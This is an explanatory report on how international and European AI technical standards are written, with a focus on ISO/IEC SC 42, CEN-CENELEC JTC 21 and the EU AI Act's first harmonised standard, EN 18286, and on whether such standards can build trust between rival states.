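# AI technical standards and trust between rival states, with CEN and CENELEC as the example

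## What technical standards are and how rival states write them together

A technical standard is a document that sets terms, tests, requirements or procedures for common use. A recognised standards body publishes it once the body's members reach consensus, and companies, laboratories and governments mostly choose whether to follow it. Standards specify the thread of a screw, the dimensions of a shipping container and the layout of an image file. Since 2018 two of the largest standards bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), have run a joint committee, SC 42, that writes standards for artificial intelligence (AI). The United States, China and Russia have all been members. Some researchers and officials hope that this kind of work can make rival states trust each other more. Others see a contest for commercial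 and political advantage, or doubt that any document can create trust unless somebody checks what states do.

A standard binds nobody by itself, unlike a law, which binds the people and companies under a state's authority, or a treaty, which binds the states that ratify it. Compliance becomes a duty only when a government adopts the standard into law, as Kerry explains in *Small Yards, Big Tents* (2024), or a buyer writes it into a contract. On the cover of the final draft of their AI management standard, ISO/IEC (2023) reminded reviewers that national regulations might one day refer to the text. A company policy rests on narrower agreement than a standard, because the firm that wrote it can change it alone. Zhao and Xu (2025), in *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards*, treat the design guidelines of Microsoft, Google and Apple separately from international, national and industry standards.

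The difference between a standard and a treaty matters most for relations between rivals. When the Chinese or American standards body votes for an AI standard, its country has not promised anyone that its companies will follow it.

### Four kinds of AI standard

A common way to sort standards is by purpose. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) reduces an existing five-category scheme to four by merging measurement and product testing, because the two overlap heavily in AI.

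Terminology standards settle what words mean. The main one for AI is ISO/IEC 22989, which defines the field's terms and describes its basic concepts. Later documents refer to it. ISO sells most of its standards, but in April 2023 SC 42 backed a request to make this one free, according to the committee history kept by ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024).

Measurement and testing standards specify how to obtain a number, so that two laboratories can compare their results. ISO/IEC TS 4213, from 2022, covers how to assess machine-learning classifiers, which sort inputs into categories such as "tumour" and "no tumour". Without an agreed method, one developer might report the share of all scans its system sorted correctly and another the share of tumours it detected, and a hospital could not tell from the two figures which system was better.

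Management standards set requirements for organisations rather than for their products. ISO/IEC 42001 lists what a company or public agency needs to run an "AI management system", meaning its policies, objectives and processes for developing, providing or using AI responsibly. ISO (2023) describes the method as a cycle of planning, doing, checking and acting, and says the standard does not cover the details of particular AI applications. A firm could therefore fully meet 42001 and still release a model that does badly on a safety test.

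Interoperability standards let products from different makers work together. iTeh Standards' *Major Developments in Information Technology Standards* (2026) lists a new example, ISO/IEC 6048-5, which defines the file structure for images compressed with JPEG AI, a format based on machine learning. With a shared file structure, one company's software can open a picture saved by another's.

Coverage across the four is uneven. Fort found in 2024 that standards bodies had put most of their effort into terminology and had only recently turned to management, with much left to do on testing and interfaces. That has since changed somewhat. In its *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025), ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 counted 40 published documents and 61 in progress, including a new series on testing AI systems, but it expected several parts of that series to take three years or more.

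### Who checks that anyone complies

Conformity assessment means checking whether a product or organisation meets stated requirements. The maker can do this itself and issue a declaration. A customer can also do it, as a bank might inspect a supplier before buying a system that scores loan applicants. Or an independent body can audit the maker and issue a certificate. Outsiders usually give this certificate the most weight, since a maker has a motive to pass itself.

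The independent certifier also has an interest in the result, because the company it audits normally pays it. Accreditation addresses this by having another body check whether the certifier is competent and impartial. In July 2025 ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001. It adds AI-specific requirements to the general rules for certifiers, on the grounds that auditors need specialised knowledge to judge how a company handles matters such as data quality and risk. According to Genorma's catalogue entry for the draft, *ISO/IEC DIS 42006* (2024), the standard is meant to make certificates comparable and reproducible. A certificate issued in Shenzhen should then mean the same as one issued in Chicago.

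All of this concerns the organisation. For AI systems themselves, SC 42 has a joint working group with CASCO, ISO's committee on conformity assessment, to develop assessment schemes. This work is new: SC 42 gave the group its support in October 2024, in the first resolution of its 14th plenary (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary*, 2024).

### The bodies and their voters

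Six organisations matter most for what follows.

| Body | Members | Who votes on a standard |
|---|---|---|
| ISO | National standards bodies, one per country, such as ANSI (United States), SAC (China) and DIN (Germany) | The national bodies, one vote each |
| IEC | National committees, one per country, for electrical and electronic technology | The national committees, one vote each |
| ITU (International Telecommunication Union) | Governments, with companies and universities as additional members | Governments, where a text touches on policy or regulation |
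| IEEE (Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers) | Individual engineers and companies | Those who join the ballot on that standard |
| CEN (European Committee for Standardization) | National standards bodies of European countries | The national bodies, with more weight for larger countries |
| CENELEC (European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardization) | National electrotechnical committees of European countries | The national committees, with more weight for larger countries |

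Of these, only ITU has governments as its members, because it belongs to the United Nations system. Fort nevertheless does not consider it the natural place for rival states to meet, and reports criticism that its loose procedures let through weak or politically motivated proposals, which led several large American companies to leave. IEEE's problem, in Fort's account, is that its participants are disproportionately American. CEN and CENELEC work through a joint committee, JTC 21, on European standards such as EN 18286 that support the EU's AI Act. That leaves ISO and IEC as the main place where American and Chinese experts draft AI standards together.

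The organisations behind national votes differ a good deal from country to country. ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, is a private non-profit organisation, and an industry committee administers the American advisory group for information technology, as ANSI's *U.S. Participation in ISO Activities* (2025) shows. China's SAC is a state agency. Kerry describes the Chinese system as state-driven, with ministries organising the companies that do the drafting, and the American one as industry-led, with government as convenor and participant. Each EU country sends its own national body. So when the United States and China agree on a standard in ISO, the agreement is between an association and a government agency, and what the American delegates learn about their Chinese counterparts may not reach anyone who makes foreign policy in Washington.

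### How ISO/IEC 42001 became a standard

The AI management standard took a little over four years from first discussion to publication. SC 42 set up an advisory group on the idea at a meeting in Tokyo in October 2019. ISO and IEC ask for a written justification study before a committee starts on a new management standard, and SC 42 approved the study in April 2020.

National bodies vote on each formal proposal for new work. A proposal passes if two-thirds of the participating members that vote approve it and several of them commit experts to write the standard. By October 2020 the proposal for 42001 had passed, and SC 42 approved the plan for the standard and assigned the drafting to its working group on foundational standards.

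Members of a working group take part as individual experts and do not cast national votes. National positions enter at the next stage, when the text circulates as a committee draft and the national bodies send in comments. Once the committee reaches consensus, ISO's central office issues the text as a draft international standard, and the national bodies have twelve weeks, ISO's standard enquiry period, to vote and comment. The public can also see the text at this stage. The AI Standards Hub, a British information service, urged its readers to comment on 42001 through the UK's national body by 2 January 2023, which required only a free account. The revised text then becomes a final draft and goes to a last ballot, which takes eight weeks according to Genorma's entry for another SC 42 standard, *ISO/IEC FDIS 5259-3* (2024). ISO and IEC published 42001 on 18 December 2023, according to Genorma's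 *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2023).

In both the enquiry and the final ballot, a draft needs approval from at least 75% of the national bodies that cast a vote, according to ISO's *International Standards in process* (2026). Under the slightly different rules that applied to 42001, two-thirds of the committee's participating members that voted had to be in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes could be negative. Abstentions did not count.

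SC 42 had 49 participating members in September 2025. If all of them voted on a draft and nobody else did, 13 votes against would defeat it. The United States and China have one vote each, so an AI standard can pass even if both object. A finished standard is therefore weak evidence of any bargain between them.

Votes come late, and most of the work is done by consensus. ISO and IEC define consensus in their shared vocabulary as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned, reached by a process that tries to take all views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments. It does not require unanimity. ISO/IEC (2026) say in their current rules that people will accept and use standards only if substantial objections are resolved. The committee's leadership judges whether consensus exists, and if there is doubt, approval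 by two-thirds of the participating members voting can be enough to move a committee draft forward.

A minority can slow a text down and extract changes, but it has no veto. The committee still often votes unanimously on its own business. SC 42 passed 34 resolutions at its October 2024 meeting near Paris, and the record lists them as unanimous unless otherwise noted. Such resolutions mostly organise work, so they show that rivals can run a committee together, which is easier than agreeing on how to test a dangerous capability. The rules also encourage a national body to abstain when it lacks agreement or expertise at home, so some of the apparent consensus is indifference.

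A single rulebook has covered ISO, IEC and their joint committees since 5 October 2026, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026). It replaced several documents, including ISO/IEC's *Consolidated JTC 1 Supplement 2023* (2023), the edition from the year 42001 was published. ISO (2026) told its members in a letter that projects will be cancelled automatically if they don't reach approval within 36 months, though a full international standard can get one extension of up to a year. Committees can also cut the proposal ballot from twelve weeks to eight. For comparison, 42001 took about 38 months from project approval to publication. The limit may push committees to work faster on AI, or to favour texts that are easier to agree on.

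### Who sits in SC 42

SC 42, in full ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, is a subcommittee of JTC 1, the joint committee of ISO and IEC on information technology. JTC 1 created SC 42 at a meeting in Vladivostok, and SC 42 held its first session in Beijing in April 2018. Its chair from the beginning has been an American, Wael William Diab, whose current term runs to the end of 2027, according to ISO. ANSI holds the secretariat, which circulates documents and manages the committee's business. The chair is supposed to set national interests aside, but the post and the secretariat still let Americans closely follow everything the committee does.

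Participating members must vote and contribute, while observing members follow the work and may comment. An early membership list from ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 had 14 observers and 22 participating members, including the United States, China and Russia. Half of the 22 were countries that belong to the EU today. By September 2025 the committee had grown to 49 participating members and 26 observers, with more than 800 experts. About 250 people attend a full meeting, half of them online.

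China plays a substantial part in this. SESEC, an office that European institutions maintain in China to follow standards work there, attended a gathering of China's national AI standards committee in late December 2025. SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025) counts over 100 Chinese experts registered in SC 42, roughly one in eight of the total. According to the report, they had led six published international standards and were leading five more. They also ran two working groups as convenors, WG 2 on data and WG 5 on computational approaches.

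China's WG 5 post is certain, but its WG 2 post is doubtful. SC 42's own list of officers, from September 2025, has a Chinese convenor for WG 5 but an American, David Boyd, for WG 2, who already held the post in November 2024. Either the WG 2 post changed hands in the three months before SESEC wrote, or SESEC's figure is wrong. On a plain reading of the September list, China had one leadership position, while the United States and Ireland had four entries each.

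The phrase "six standards led" suggests more power over binding text than China has had. Only two of the six are full international standards, one on a process for data quality and one on the architecture of knowledge engineering. Another two are technical specifications, which cover subjects not yet ready for a full standard: the classifier document TS 4213 and one on the controllability of automated AI systems. The remaining two are technical reports, which give information and contain no requirements. The Chinese contribution is still not trivial, because controllability and testing are close to the centre of AI safety, and one of the five projects under way gives guidance on the risks of generative AI.

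Russia's position is more awkward, but it has stayed in ISO. When sanctions raised doubts about whether Western experts could sit in the same meetings as Russians, ISO's secretary-general, Sergio Mujica, told members that they could take part in technical work even with Russian representatives present, and spoke of "collaboration across borders as a driver for peace". The parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2025), listed the United States, China, Russia, Iran and Belarus among the participating members at its session in Chengdu in November 2025. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) listed the United States, China and Russia again in São Paulo in May 2026. A small vote in another ISO committee gives some idea of the mood among members. ISO/TC 154 (2026), which deals with documents and data in commerce and administration, appointed two people to represent it in SC 42 after the Korean and Russian bodies had put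 forward candidates. Seven members approved, none objected and twelve abstained. The record gives no reason for the abstentions, which may reflect only a lack of interest.

### Why trade law gives these documents weight

The World Trade Organization (WTO) Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade gives governments a legal reason to use international standards that are otherwise voluntary. Different national rules for the same product can keep foreign goods out as effectively as a tariff, so the agreement requires WTO members to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate for the purpose. If a regulation serves a legitimate aim, such as safety, and follows an international standard, other members must start from the presumption that it is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade. A government that departs from the standard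 may have to defend its choice.

The people who write an international standard also write the default for many countries' laws. The United States, China, Russia and the EU all belong to the WTO.

A WTO committee has set out six principles for deciding whether a standard counts as international: transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, coherence, and attention to developing countries. The agreement itself does not name ISO or IEC as the source of such standards, but both bodies cite the principles at the front of their rulebook and present their procedures as a way to safeguard them. This helps explain why they are reluctant to shut anyone out, since excluding Russia or China would weaken their claim to write international standards.

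The agreement covers only goods, however, and much AI reaches its users as an online service, which falls under other, looser WTO rules. National security also counts as a legitimate aim for a regulation, and governments increasingly describe AI as a matter of national security. The presumption is therefore likely to matter far more for a medical scanner that contains AI than for a frontier model that a government regards as a strategic asset.

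### Three things called trust

Standards bodies often use the word "trust", and they nearly always mean a buyer's reliance on a product. ISO advertises its 42001 standard as a way to enhance trust in AI applications, and SC 42 has a working group on trustworthiness. A hospital trusts a diagnostic system in this sense when it buys the system because an accredited certifier has audited the maker. Buyers can also trust products from a rival state in this way. A Chinese hospital might rely on an American scanner for years while relations between the two governments worsened.

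A second meaning of trust is predictability, or how well one state can foresee what another will do. Common terms and tests plausibly improve predictability. If Chinese and American laboratories measure a model's abilities in the same way, officials on each side can read the other's published results without guessing what the numbers mean. But predictability does not require goodwill, since a government can be quite sure that its rival will break an agreement.

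The third is one state's willingness to rely on another's conduct when it would suffer if the other cheated. Suppose two governments agree that their companies will withhold any model that fails a certain test, such as one that checks whether it can help make biological weapons. Each government gives up sales and perhaps military advantage if it keeps its word, and each is worse off if the other secretly releases such a model. A government that keeps the agreement without being certain that the other will do the same is trusting it. The question of whether AI standards can build trust between rival states is about this willingness, so showing that standards satisfy customers or improve forecasts is not enough to answer it.

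Authors do not always distinguish these meanings. Fort, for instance, considers standards written jointly by the United States and China well suited to "foster mutual trust", and gives plans for incident response and recovery as an example. If each government knew the other's plan, it would be less likely to mistake an accident for an attack. That would make each more predictable to the other, but it might not make either willing to take a risk on the other's promise.

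Diplomats have long worked on predictability on its own through confidence-building measures. These are steps between states, such as notification or an exchange of information, that aim to reduce the misreading of intentions without limiting anyone's weapons or capabilities. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, for example, the states of the two Cold War blocs agreed to announce military manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops three weeks ahead, but remained free to hold them. An AI standard could support a similar arrangement. SC 42 already has a project on reporting AI incidents, which might one day supply a common format for such notices between governments. A government that received them regularly would know more about its rival's accidents, but would still have to decide whether to believe that the list was complete.

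## How CEN and CENELEC write standards for the EU's AI Act

Under the European Union's AI Act, a voluntary standard can acquire legal weight. The Act, which entered into force in August 2024, bans a few uses of AI and sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps run a power grid. Most of these requirements are general. Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" but gives no figure or method of measurement. Two private associations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the standards that supply this kind of detail.

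Since 1985, according to the European Commission, the EU's executive, EU product laws have set only "essential requirements" and left the technical details to European standards bodies. CEN, CENELEC and the telecommunications body ETSI can all write harmonised standards, which are standards the Commission requests in support of an EU law. The AI Act makes this method harder to apply, because its requirements protect fundamental rights, such as freedom from discrimination, as well as health and safety. A laboratory can test whether a toy catches fire, but experts disagree much more about when a hiring tool treats women unfairly.

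### Members inside and outside the EU

CENELEC covers electrical engineering and CEN covers most other technical fields. Both have members in the same 34 countries: the 27 EU states, the United Kingdom, Norway, Iceland, Switzerland, Türkiye, Serbia and North Macedonia (listed on the cover of a draft reproduced in CEN's *Artificial intelligence*, 2026). Neither has members in the United States, China or Russia.

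When CEN and CENELEC adopt a European standard, every member must make it a national standard without alteration and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it. The British Standards Institution therefore has to adopt standards that support the AI Act, although the Act does not apply in the United Kingdom. ISO does not impose this duty, so its members can vote for a standard and then ignore it at home. Accepting the duty was easier for the European members because most of them share a single market and courts that settle disputes about it, while China and the United States share neither.

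American companies take part even though the American standards body cannot. Experts join by applying to a national standards body in Europe, so a multinational with staff in Dublin or Munich can easily put experts forward. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) confirms that the Irish standards body held a full meeting of the AI committee in Microsoft's Dublin office in February 2024. The next meeting was at the university in Bath.

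CEN and CENELEC set up that committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. The Danish standards body runs its secretariat. According to CEN-CENELEC's page on the committee, its two main tasks are to adopt suitable international standards, including those of SC 42, and to write European ones where European markets, society or law need something different.

### From request to citation

By October 2026, one standard, EN 18286:2026, had gone from a Commission request to legal effect under the AI Act. It sets requirements for a quality management system, meaning the policies, procedures and records a company uses to make sure its AI systems comply with the law.

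| Step | Who acts | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Request | European Commission | May 2023, replaced June 2025 |
| Drafting | Experts in JTC 21 | Draft ready October 2025 |
| Public enquiry | National members, who gather comments | From 30 October 2025 |
| Vote | National members, with more weight for larger countries | Closed 11 June 2026 |
| Ratification and publication | CEN and CENELEC | Summer 2026 |
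| Assessment | European Commission | Before the citation in October |
| Citation in the Official Journal | European Commission | 14 October 2026 |

The European Commission first requested standards more than a year before the Act became law, so that they would be ready when companies needed them. It replaced the request in June 2025 to match the Act's final text. It asked for standards on ten subjects: risk management, datasets, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. CEN and CENELEC accepted and must report on progress every six months.

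Experts from more than 20 countries take part in the drafting, according to a presentation by the committee's Danish secretary in the Council of the European Union's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). JTC 21's working group on "operational aspects", led by a representative of small businesses, produced EN 18286 and is also responsible for the standards on risk management and conformity assessment.

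The European Commission monitors the drafting closely. In February 2026 it told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that seven of its officials were observers in JTC 21. They cannot vote and do not draft, but they attend meetings at every level and explain how the Commission interprets the law. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the existing drafts and found problems with the level of detail, the scope of individual standards and how the standards fitted together. Although the drafting is legally a private activity, the experts have a fair idea throughout of what the Commission will accept.

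Anyone can comment on the draft through a national member during the public enquiry. The enquiry on EN 18286 opened on 30 October 2025, according to the online reference site Longterm Wiki. Each national body runs the consultation in its own country. Slovenia's, for example, issued the English text under its own number with a Slovenian title page.

CEN and CENELEC's rules provide for a formal vote by the national members after the enquiry, followed by ratification. Larger countries' votes count for more, whereas in ISO Malta's vote counts as much as Germany's.

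The members approved EN 18286 in June, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), and the standard's catalogue entry shows the vote on formal approval closing on 11 June. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, lists 12 July as the date CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard, but this is probably the date of ratification, which follows the vote. The catalogue entry gives 4 August as the publication date, apparently a planned date, because the entry still listed the standard as unpublished.

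Before a standard approved by CEN and CENELEC can have legal effect, the Commission assesses whether it does what the law requires. The Commission can use outside consultants for this, but for AI it relies on its own staff, mainly in the AI Office, the department that supervises the Act. They use a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Under the checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible and objective, and it should regulate the design and properties of the product, not the competence of the company. EN 18286 fits the last criterion poorly because it is a quality management standard and almost entirely about the company. The Commission accepted it anyway, presumably because the article it supports is also about the company.

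The Commission's decision to cite EN 18286 took effect on 14 October 2026, when the EU's Official Journal published it. A company that follows the standard now benefits from the presumption of conformity, which means authorities must presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This shifts the burden of proof to the authorities. For example, once the Act's duties apply, a regulator in Lyon might suspect that a maker of recruitment software has poor quality controls. If the maker follows EN 18286, the regulator has to show that the controls fall short of the Act; otherwise, the maker has to show that they comply.

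The presumption can also affect who checks a system. For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, the provider (the company that puts a system on the market under its own name) assesses itself. The exception is biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces. Providers of these can choose self-assessment only if they have applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own substitute for them. Otherwise, they must bring in an outside body. Applying harmonised standards therefore sometimes replaces an independent check, which matters to anyone who hopes to base trust on certificates.

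Companies do not have to follow a harmonised standard. The October 2025 draft of EN 18286 describes four ways to show compliance with the Act's essential requirements: cited harmonised standards, "common specifications", other standards, or a technical solution the company devises itself. A small company without a legal department will probably find a cited standard much the easiest.

If the standards bodies refuse a request, deliver late or produce something inadequate, Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission write its own technical requirements, called common specifications, which also give the presumption of conformity. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to write any, though it would reconsider if it found the finished standards unsatisfactory. It preferred to fill gaps with guidance. Its reluctance is understandable, because it would lack much of the engineering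 expertise that companies bring to JTC 21. Still, the power gives it some leverage over a slow committee.

A member state or the European Parliament can object that a cited standard does not fully meet the law's requirements. The Commission then decides whether to keep the citation, restrict it or withdraw it.

### What EN 18286 covers and leaves out

EN 18286 supports Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a quality management system. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* calls it the first harmonised standard for the Act and one of the first parts of a larger set.

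In rough outline, the October 2025 draft would have the maker of recruitment software identify all the legal requirements that apply to its product and write down a strategy for meeting them. The company would assign responsibilities and make sure that the people who hold them are competent. It would plan the stages of the product's life, from first design to retirement, and set procedures for testing, managing data and dealing with suppliers. After the sale, it would monitor the software's performance and report serious incidents, which can include breaches of anti-discrimination law. An annex describes how to consult the people the system might affect, in this case job applicants.

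In the draft of EN 18286, quality means complying with regulation, whereas in ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, it includes meeting customers' expectations. A hiring tool that illegally screens out older applicants would therefore be of poor quality under EN 18286, even if the employer using it were delighted with it.

EN 18286 does not cover Articles 9 to 15, which set the requirements for the AI systems themselves on risk management, data, technical documentation, logging, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A company that follows the standard must have a plan for meeting these requirements, but the standard does not specify how accurate its system should be or how to test for bias. Other standards are supposed to do that, and a separate one will deal with the conformity assessment procedures in Article 43. The presumption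 of conformity that began in October therefore covers a company's organisation but not yet the behaviour of its AI systems.

A larger gap is that the European system has so far produced no standard for general-purpose models, the large models behind systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A pact between rival states on dangerous AI would have to deal with these models above all. The Act also provides for harmonised standards on them, but the Commission had not requested any by October 2026, according to the European Parliament briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated). Developers can follow a code of practice instead, but only a harmonised standard gives the presumption of conformity.

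### Borrowing from ISO and IEC

CEN and CENELEC can build on international standards when they write European ones. Under the Vienna Agreement of 1991, ISO and CEN can develop a standard together, with one of them in the lead and both voting on the text in parallel. If both approve it, the same document becomes an international and a European standard. CEN can also adopt an existing ISO standard. The Frankfurt Agreement of 2016 sets out much the same arrangement for IEC and CENELEC. Under this agreement, CENELEC also offers new projects to IEC first, so it writes its own electrical standards mainly when IEC does not take up the work.

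Under these arrangements, text that Chinese and American experts helped write can become a national standard in 34 European countries. In 2023, CEN and CENELEC adopted one such text, ISO/IEC 22989, which defines AI terms.

The Commission examined ISO/IEC 42001, an AI management standard whose title suggests a close match for Article 17, and ruled it unsuitable for the same treatment. In its reply to the Ombudsman, it said that the standard has a different concept of risk from the Act and that its management system has a different overall objective. ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation manage AI responsibly according to objectives that the organisation largely sets for itself, whereas Article 17 requires a provider to ensure that its products comply with the Act. A company could follow the standard well and still fail to meet Article 17, so the Commission asked for a new standard.

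The European standards still draw on SC 42's work. The October 2025 draft of EN 18286 takes its definitions of inference, training, prediction and machine learning model from ISO/IEC 22989, and an annex matches its clauses with those of ISO/IEC 42001, which should help companies to combine the two. But it uses the Act's definition of "AI system", the term that determines what the law applies to. The drafters could share vocabulary with the rest of the world except where a definition decided who had a legal duty. Rival states trying to agree on common AI rules are likely to follow the same pattern, probably in a stronger form, since the EU would not rely on SC 42's management standard even though many EU countries sit on the committee.

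The decision also has to be compatible with the WTO's rules on international standards. Those rules make an exception for inappropriate standards, and the Commission's finding that 42001 could not meet the aims of Article 17 is the kind of argument the exception allows. In its 2025 response to Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying in Brussels, the Commission wrote that some other international texts might still fit European law, partly because European experts had worked on them with that in mind.

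### Missed deadlines

The first request gave CEN and CENELEC until April 2025, but they missed that deadline. A new request in June 2025 extended it to August 2026, according to the JTC 21 secretary's presentation. The Parliament's briefing gives August 2025, which is probably a mistake, as it would have left two months for standards that had not yet reached the public enquiry. The members approved EN 18286 before the August 2026 deadline, but the other standards missed it.

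In September 2025, the secretary gave several reasons for the slow progress: the standards were technically complex and the first of their kind, consensus among so many interests took time, and many of the experts who had joined the committee had never written a standard. The wide participation that the EU had encouraged slowed the work.

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted measures to speed up work on the standards. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes the measures as exceptional and temporary. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, which would then go to the working groups "for information and final comments". If the enquiry on a draft went well, CEN and CENELEC would publish the standard without a formal vote and save any comments from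 the enquiry for the next version. They aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

These measures could be criticised for weakening the consensus that gives a standard its authority. Under the new procedure, most experts in the working groups would see the six drafts only near the end, and a sound objection raised during a successful enquiry could not change the edition that companies would use. CEN and CENELEC said that they had consulted the organisations that represent consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment, and that the enquiry would remain open to everyone. But people who can comment without affecting the text have lost much of their influence, which is especially serious when the text is about to shift the burden of proof in law. The catalogue records a closed vote on formal approval for EN 18286, which suggests that the national members were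 able to vote on that standard.

The faster procedure still came too late for the Act's original timetable. Most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 8 July the EU adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, to postpone them. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the duties were due to apply. For the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and law enforcement, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than first planned.

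The regulation attributes the postponement to late standards, missing guidance and common specifications, and delays by some member states in setting up their national authorities. CEN and CENELEC, which are private associations, were therefore not solely responsible for the delay. But lawmakers had made the Act depend on technical documents they did not control, and they had to move its dates when those documents were not ready in time.

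All the requested standards except EN 18286 were still in development on 21 October 2026, when the Parliament's research service last updated its briefing. The unfinished ones include standards on risk management, cybersecurity and conformity assessment, a framework for trustworthiness, and more specialised texts on datasets, bias and computer vision. CEN and CENELEC have set themselves a target of the end of December for the key standards, and are unlikely to meet it in full.

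The new dates may also be tight. EN 18286 took almost a year from the start of its enquiry to its citation. If another standard entered its enquiry in January 2027 and took as long, it would gain legal effect at about the time the duties for listed uses begin, leaving companies no time to adapt to it. Skipping the formal vote would save some weeks. The regulation adds to the workload because the Commission is to request further standards for products that fall under both the AI Act and another safety law. These standards have to build on the harmonised standards already cited.

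The 2026 regulation moves machinery out of the Act's main regime and requires the Commission to write equivalent AI requirements into the EU's separate law on machines. Until AI standards for that law exist, a manufacturer of industrial robots can use the AI Act's harmonised standards to show that it complies, but most of the Act's requirements do not have harmonised standards yet.

### Who takes part, and who can see them

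More than half of JTC 21's members worked for companies or consultancies, according to a count Corporate Europe Observatory published in January 2025. Of the 143 members it identified, 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies (together 55%), while 9% represented civil society (Euronews, 2025). Almost a quarter of the corporate representatives came from American companies, including four each from Microsoft and IBM.

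In January 2025 the Commission replied that the count was incomplete because the committee had more than 200 registered experts. It accepted that most participants came from industry, which it called a "functional feature" of technical standards. But its later reply to the Ombudsman mentioned a questionnaire, launched in March 2025 by JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness, in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

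The two sets of figures are hard to compare. Corporate Europe Observatory counted consultants together with companies, while the questionnaire had a category for independents that some of those consultants could have chosen. The questionnaire's results also depended on who answered, and they are on an internal platform that the public cannot see. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no official statistics and that the platform shows only which national body appointed an expert, not who employs them. On this evidence, industry and its consultants probably had a majority in early 2025, but it is much harder to say whether they still do.

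A headcount is only a rough measure of influence. The organisation that represents small businesses leads the working group responsible for EN 18286, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group and contributed to the standard from the start. Public money helps such groups take part. The EU pays ANEC about €1.37 million a year for all its standards work, not only on AI, and gives the trade union confederation ETUC €366,000. A large technology company, by contrast, can easily afford to assign several engineers to a single draft.

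The committee's work is also more confidential than people used to lawmaking might expect. Members may not pass working documents to outsiders. When they use information from meetings that is not in the official minutes, the code of conduct forbids them to identify other participants or their employers without consent. The minutes are not public either. The Commission suggested that people who wanted to see them register with a national standards body and join the work.

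In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman, basing its argument on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court held that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that the Commission must monitor how the standards bodies write them. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards. The group concluded that the drafting should be open too. It wanted the Commission to publish the minutes and the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and ensure a balanced membership, much as the Commission does for its own expert advisory groups.

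The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry that September and sent the Commission a list of questions (Anjinho, 2025). The Commission answered that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so the court's ruling on disclosure does not cover drafts and minutes. It added that releasing these would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which earn money from their documents. It also refused to apply the rules for expert groups, which require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest, because this would exclude every company that makes AI and, with them, much of the committee's technical knowledge. That is a good reason not to apply the conflict rule, but not a good reason to keep affiliations secret, since publishing an engineer's employer would not exclude anyone.

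Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 without a finding of maladministration. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that she found the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to involve civil society more. She also encouraged the Commission to press for more transparent procedures and made a series of suggestions. The Ombudsman's announcement two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), emphasized the request for more transparency. Her inquiry concerned the Commission's conduct, so it does not settle whether JTC 21 is balanced.

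Foreign governments have access to roughly the same information as the campaigners. Officials in Beijing can read the enquiry draft of EN 18286 and the final text. A Chinese company can follow the standard to sell in Europe, since the draft covers providers wherever they are located. But public records do not show which companies argued for which clause. If officials suspect that a European standard favours European or American firms, the procedure gives them little evidence to confirm or rule out that suspicion.

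In October 2026 the Commission proposed to reform European standard-setting, which is governed by a 2012 regulation. The Commission's June 2025 evaluation of that regulation had found that organisations representing consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment still struggled with long procedures, the cost of taking part and a shortage of people who know how standards work. The Parliament and the member states must agree to any amendment, so JTC 21 will probably finish most of its current drafts under the existing rules.

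## The case that shared standards build trust

Peter Cihon, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, made an early and detailed case that AI standards could help rival states trust each other. In *Standards for AI Governance* (2019), he feared that countries would compete for AI companies by keeping oversight weak. He thought international standards could counter this and "build trust among participating researchers, labs, and states". The standards would not need a new treaty or agency, since the standards bodies ISO and IEEE already existed. He mainly proposed that the leading AI laboratories join the standards committees, where they were largely absent at the time.

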